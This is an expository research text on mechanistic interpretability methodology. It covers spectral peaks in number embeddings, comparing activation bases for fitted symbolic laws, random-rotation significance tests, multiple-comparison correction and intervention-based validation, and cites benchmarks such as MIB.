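In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of transformers, recurrent networks and older word-embedding models. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because round numbers are common, so the peaks alone don't show that all of these systems have learned remainders.

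A peak shows only that the average embedding differs between last digits. Suppose a number with tens digit t and last digit u has the coordinate u + Bt. The average for each last digit is u plus a constant, so B does not affect the strength of the waves with period 10 and its fractions. If B is 0.05, numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.45, well apart from those ending in 4. If B is 1, then 9, 18 and 27 all have the coordinate 9, so the coordinate no longer identifies the last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak can be arbitrarily large while a linear classifier for remainders is barely more accurate than guessing.

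Experiments also show that a model can have strong period-10 waves even when a linear probe cannot read the last digit from it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer with 300 million parameters. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored close to 0 after training on the same text, although its period-10 waves were stronger. Replacing every number in the training text with one drawn at random, while keeping the overall frequency of each number, also left the spectral peaks in place but reduced a transformer's probe score to chance. A spectrum alone is therefore poor evidence for a law, and the case for waves in GPT-J and Llama rests on the interventions.

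The periods depend on the training task. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, the models learned clear circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 if the numbers were spread over several tokens. If each number fit in one token, the representation varied with the optimiser and the random seed. Models trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. Periods 2, 5 and 10 are therefore a sensible first guess for a model pretrained on ordinary text, but not for a network trained only on short sums.

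## Comparing bases and testing the law

The studies of addition used different models, prompts and ranges of numbers, so their results cannot show which basis suits the computation best. A fair comparison fits every basis to the same activations, under rules set in advance. The six steps below explain how to do this and can also serve as a checklist for judging a published law.

### Step 1: fix the target, the operators and the accuracy

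Researchers should write down the layer, token position, prompts, operators, complexity weights, size limit and rule for picking a formula before looking at any fit. Each choice they leave open gives the search another chance to find a good fit by luck.

The accuracy required of a law should depend on what the model does with the quantity. The straight line in GPT-J had an R² of 0.997 and was still too imprecise for addition. For a reading to round to the right whole number about 95% of the time, its errors need a standard deviation of about 0.25. Over the numbers 0 to 99, that means an R² of about 0.9999.

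If the law predicts an output, the target should be the model's own answer, including its mistakes. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) trained a subspace of Gemma 2 2B so that copying it from one four-choice science question to another would carry over the position of the chosen answer. In the 111 test pairs where the model had answered the first question wrongly, the copied subspace carried over the wrong answer 86% of the time when trained on the model's own probabilities, and 72% of the time when trained on the correct answers. A formula fitted to correct answers likewise partly describes the task rather than the model.

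### Step 2: compare whole fronts

Each basis should get the same prompts, the same number of candidate variables and the same search time. A basis fitted for the purpose should also pay for its own description length. The comparison is then between Pareto fronts, because the winner can change with the length of the formula. Suppose that two bases give these held-out values of R²:

| Nodes allowed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
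|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Principal components | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The components do better at 10 nodes and the neurons do better at 20. The components have the higher average, 0.71 against 0.64, but only the neurons reach 0.9. The choice between judging by the average and judging by the threshold belongs in step 1.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a precedent for scoring whole curves. One half of the benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. It measures how well circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, reproduce the model's behaviour. The score is the area between the resulting curve and perfect agreement, so no single size can decide the ranking.

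For input-to-activation laws, changing the basis also changes what the formulas predict. A coordinate that is zero on nearly every input has a very short formula, so a basis could score best just by containing many such coordinates. To avoid this, one can fit all the coordinates of a subspace, add up the nodes in their formulas, convert the predictions back to activation vectors, and measure how much of the subspace's variance they explain together.

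### Step 3: repeat the fit in random rotations

Some basis has to come first, so winning the comparison does not show that its axes are special. The random-rotation test compares them with arbitrary axes in the same subspace:

1. Take the k coordinates used in the fit and scale each to variance 1, so that no single one dominates the mixtures.
2. Draw a random rotation by filling a k × k matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and making its columns perpendicular and of unit length.
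3. Rotate the coordinates and repeat the entire search with the same settings.
4. Record the same score as for the real basis, such as the held-out R² of the best formula with at most 15 nodes.
5. After N rotations, compute p = (1 + the number that scored at least as well as the real basis)/(N + 1).

If 3 of 199 rotations do as well as the real basis, p is 4/200, or 0.02. A p of 0.01 requires at least 99 rotations.

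The test has little power in a small subspace. For the law y = x₁² with independent Gaussian coordinates, a random rotation of two axes has a 29% chance of producing an axis that explains at least 90% of y by itself. The chance is about 8% with three axes and about four in a million with ten. A law in two coordinates can therefore pass only if the score requires much higher accuracy, or if the rotations also mix in other coordinates from the layer.

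For neurons, the rotation should come after the nonlinearity. If the neurons then do better than the rotated directions, part of their advantage comes from the architecture. Even before training, a ReLU neuron that depends on one quantity has one kink, while a mixture of ten such neurons can have ten and needs a longer formula. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the advantage comes from the ReLU alone. The residual stream's basis has no such built-in advantage, so a better result than in a rotated basis would point to training, for instance to the Adam optimiser.

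Rotation is too easy a comparison for sparse-autoencoder latents because it destroys their zeros. A random dictionary is harder to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some of the weights stayed at random values. The trained ones explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at predicting a concept from a single latent in only 21, and at editing the model's behaviour in only 20, though with three seeds per version the tests could easily have missed real differences.

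The test is uninformative for rotation-invariant fits. For a ridge probe or a symbolic search on principal components, all the scores tie, so p is 1 whether or not the law is real. Testing these fits requires other comparisons, such as the surrogate data and control tasks described earlier.

### Correcting for the size of the search

Suppose a project tries 4 bases in each of 30 layers for 20 targets, for a total of 2,400 fits. If none of them reflects a real law, about 24 will still pass a test at the 1% level. If 60 pass, chance could account for about 40% of them.

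The fits to different layers are not independent either. Successive layers share the residual stream, so a chance pattern in layer 10 will often reappear in layers 11 and 12. Finding a law in ten consecutive layers is therefore much weaker evidence than finding it in ten independent fits.

Dividing the usual 5% threshold by the 2,400 fits gives 1 in 48,000. To reach that level, the random-rotation test would need at least 47,999 rotations per fit, each with its own symbolic search. It takes less compute to treat the fits as exploration, pick one law and test it once on something new.

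Testing on new prompts may not reveal that a fit is a coincidence. The network is deterministic, so if a coordinate happens to follow a neat curve over the numbers 0 to 99, it will do so again when the same numbers appear in similar sentences. A network trained from another random seed is a better test because its coincidental patterns are different. When only one network exists, one can repeat the whole search in each rotated basis and compare the best result from the original basis with the best from each rotation. With 99 rotations, this takes 237,600 individual searches, which is a good reason to try fewer layers and targets.

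### Step 4: rewrite the law in a second basis

If the second basis is only a rotation of the first, the rewritten law makes identical predictions and the check is useless. The check tests the law when the second set of directions comes from a different source, such as the network's weights.

For example, suppose that a fit on two principal components, p₁ and p₂, gives a circle of radius 2:

h(n) ≈ μ + 2 cos(wn) p₁ + 2 sin(wn) p₂

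Now take a neuron in the next MLP whose incoming weights g satisfy g·p₁ = 0.6 and g·p₂ = 0.8. Ignoring normalisation, its value before the nonlinearity should be a constant plus

1.2 cos wn + 1.6 sin wn = 2 cos(wn − 53°)

The weights determine both the size of the wave and its phase, so there are no free parameters to fit. If the neuron peaks somewhere other than predicted, its input also includes something that the circle leaves out. Checking a few hundred neurons this way is a much stricter test of the law than getting a high R² on the components.

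When the coordinates are arbitrary, researchers can test the law by checking what it implies about the original system. Tan and colleagues did this by mapping the path traced by their Lorenz formulas back to the original coordinates.

### Step 5: hold out a range, a seed and a model

Holding out a range of inputs, such as 80 to 99, tests whether the formula holds beyond the inputs used to fit it. Retraining the network and any dictionary with another seed tests whether the law depends on one training run. Repeating the analysis on another model tests how general the law is. The researcher should say beforehand which parts of the law have to recur. Modular-addition networks share the form of their neuron formulas but differ in their frequencies, and the scale of a ReLU neuron is arbitrary, so requiring equal constants would reject good laws.

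A law fitted to a model's predictions may not hold on other samples, even when the predictions are accurate. Tan and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues in 2025 on transformers trained to predict the motion of planets. The models predicted well, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, none of them Newton's. A researcher who fitted only one sample could have reported the resulting formula as the law inside the model.

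Holding out a prompt format is also a useful test. In another experiment, Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace that carried the position of the correct answer in questions with capital letters as labels. Copying it from one question to another worked on every test pair when both questions used lowercase letters, and in 92% to 96% of pairs when the copy went from digit labels to capital letters. In the opposite direction it worked in only 45% to 49%, although the model answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly. The variable was evidently present with digit labels, but the answer no longer depended on it alone. An input-to-activation law could therefore hold across this change of format while an activation-to-output law failed.

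### Step 6: set the variable to a new value

A law that passes the first five steps may still describe something the network does not use. To find out, change the variable and see whether the output changes by the predicted amount. If the readout is z = w·h and the signal direction is a, the edit that moves z to a new value z* is

h′ = h + (z* − z)a/(w·a)

and for an output law y = f(z), the predicted change is f(z*) − f(z). Suppose the law is y = 3 ln z. Moving z from 10 to 20 should raise the output by 2.08, and moving it from 20 to 40 should raise it by 2.08 again. Under a linear law, the second change would be twice the first. Several such edits, within the range that z normally covers, give a plot of measured against predicted changes, which should lie along a line of slope 1 through zero.

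An effect that is too large counts against the law as much as one that is too small. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how learned directions produce effects that are too large. They compare these effects with the effect of copying the whole activation vector from one prompt to another, which involves no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of the vector add up to the effect of the whole. The effect of one part can therefore exceed the effect of the whole only if the rest of the vector moves the output in the opposite direction.

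In their two-dimensional example, the activations of two prompts differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output changes by 1 per unit along each axis, so w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ = 1. Copying only the part along a unit direction d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). For the direction halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5°, that is 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.21. The extra 0.21 comes from moving the state along the second axis, where the two prompts do not differ.

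A formula fitted to ordinary runs would predict a change of 1 from this copy, the difference in output between the two prompts, so the law would fail step 6 by 21%. In a real model the gap can be much larger. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the last state before the output, a direction trained by distributed alignment search changed the answer about three times as much as copying the whole state did. The cause was mostly the training objective, cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the intended answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole-state effect, the directions' effects came close to it across fourteen models.

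An effect that is too small is harder to interpret, because later layers can partly compensate for an edit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this happens after researchers remove attention heads, and that the amount of compensation varies between inputs. Measuring the effect in the next layer as well as at the output helps to distinguish compensation from a wrong formula.

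The researcher must also not tune any part of the edit to get the desired output. Muratore and Mathis trained a controller that moves Gemma's activations to produce any requested answer. It succeeded on 94.8% of held-out requests, compared with 34.2% for the same kind of controller in a random subspace. It could also produce requested mixtures of answers that no prompt had elicited. These results don't test a law, because the controller learned which edit produces which answer. To test a law, the researcher must calculate the size of the edit from the formula before seeing the result.

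### Which bases isolate causal variables

No benchmark yet ranks bases by the length of the laws they give. The nearest evidence comes from the other half of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a basis can isolate a variable, such as the carry in addition. Like distributed alignment search, it copies the coordinates selected for that variable from one prompt to another. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

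Mueller and colleagues tested single coordinates, principal components and latents, using training data to select the relevant ones. They also tested directions learned by distributed alignment search. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last row comes from Muratore and Mathis, who added random subspaces of the same size as the learned ones.

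| Basis | Position of the answer | Carry in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Single coordinates | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Autoencoder latents | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | not reported |

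The learned directions did best on all three variables, as expected, because they were trained to maximise the score itself. More interestingly, latents and components generally did no better than single coordinates. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are entries of the residual stream, so the comparison did not test neurons after a nonlinearity. The components were also at a disadvantage in the first column, where only about 100 training examples were available.

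The carry scores are low everywhere, and close to chance for Gemma 2 2B. The carry column differs between versions of the paper, but Muratore and Mathis reproduced the figures above from the released code. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or that it may not lie along straight directions. The first explanation would better fit the helix account of addition, because adding angles on circles requires no explicit carry.

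Later entries raised some scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that adding a nonlinear step to the training of the learned directions raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70. The step did not improve the score for the carry, which was 53. They warn that flexible methods can find variables that the model does not contain. Muratore and Mathis replaced the labels from the proposed algorithm with the model's own answers and reached 80 on the position of the answer and 52 on the carry. With equal data and training time, however, their method performed about as well as distributed alignment search.

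A high score on this benchmark does not imply a short law. As with distributed alignment search, copying a subspace leaves the axes inside it arbitrary. The copy adds PPᵀΔ to the activations, where the columns of P are the axes, and rotating them by Q changes nothing because (PQ)(PQ)ᵀ = PPᵀ. A 16-dimensional subspace can therefore isolate a variable perfectly without showing which of its infinitely many bases gives the shortest formula. Most of the benchmark's variables also have no numerical shape for a law to describe. For example, the carry is always 0 or 1, and a straight line fits any function of a two-valued variable exactly.

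One task comes closer to testing a law. GPT-2 reads sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the output is the difference between its scores for the two names. Mueller and colleagues fitted this difference as a linear formula in two yes-or-no variables, the position and identity of the repeated name. They changed each variable inside four attention heads and compared the output with the formula. The mean squared errors for position and identity were 2.20 and 2.08 with learned directions, 2.22 and 2.35 with single coordinates, and 2.45 and 2.82 with whole heads. The choice of basis mattered little for position and somewhat more for identity. This is step 6 applied to a very simple law, and the same scoring would work for a variable with many values.

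### What such results permit one to infer

Under a standard definition, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mechanistic explanation must identify particular components, fit them together into a whole, predict new examples and hold under interventions. A formula that passes steps 5 and 6 meets the last two requirements but may not meet the first two, since y = 3 ln z can hold whether z reaches the output through one attention head or twenty neurons.

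Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. Deleting a component can show that the output depends on it, but many different roles would produce the same drop in performance. A quantitative law has an advantage over ordinary ablation here because it predicts a different change for each value of z, and rival accounts that predict the same change at zero will usually predict different changes at other values.

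They also argue that researchers should treat what they are explaining, whether a neuron, direction or circuit, as a hypothesis. The choice of basis is a hypothesis too. They mention that researchers could still read out task variables from the prefrontal cortex after leaving out the neurons that individually responded to those variables. Researchers can check a fitted law in a similar way by deleting the neuron or component that follows it and fitting the remaining activations again. If the same law appears just as clearly, that neuron or component was one of many places where the network stores the quantity.

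Their advice to look for whatever stays the same across conditions and move the explanation to that level is more debatable. Their example is the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that latents are unstable but subspaces are more reproducible. But large subspaces overlap partly by chance, so stability at a higher level is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds chance at that level.

*Position* (2026) asks papers that make causal claims to disclose the assumptions behind them. For a fitted law, the main assumption is that the edit in step 6 changed z and nothing else that affects the output. Another is that there is a true variable to find. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers use "feature" for neurons, dictionary entries and other internal units, while causal representation learning starts from true factors that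 generated the data. The claim "the network represents the logarithm of n" requires such a factor, but the weaker claim "this direction follows 3 ln n on these prompts" does not. Evidence for the stronger claim has to rule out other smooth curves and other coordinates. Many disputes over number representations in language models come from reading the weaker kind of claim as the stronger kind.

### Choosing a first basis

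The best basis to try first depends on what the law is for. Each basis can produce a false law in its own way, and the last column gives a test for that failure.

| Purpose of the law | First basis to try | Main risk | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe units in a small network trained on one task | Neurons after the nonlinearity | The formula holds only when the neuron is strongly active | Replace the neurons with their formulas and measure the loss |
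| See how a layer arranges a quantity, with no prior hypothesis | Principal components | Smooth data produce waves | Surrogate data with the same smoothness, and a longer range of inputs |
| Test for a quantity that theory specifies in advance | Linear probe | The label determines the shape of the law | Rival labels, scored on a held-out end of the range |
| Predict an output from one internal variable | Direction trained by interventions | The training objective inflates the effect | Set new values and compare the changes with the formula and with copying the whole state |
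| Look for unknown variables in a large model | Sparse-autoencoder latents | One quantity is split among many latents | Refit in other dictionaries, and on groups of latents together |
| Find equations for a whole system | Coordinates learned with the law | The map to the coordinates does the computing | Count the map's description length, and test on values left out of its training |
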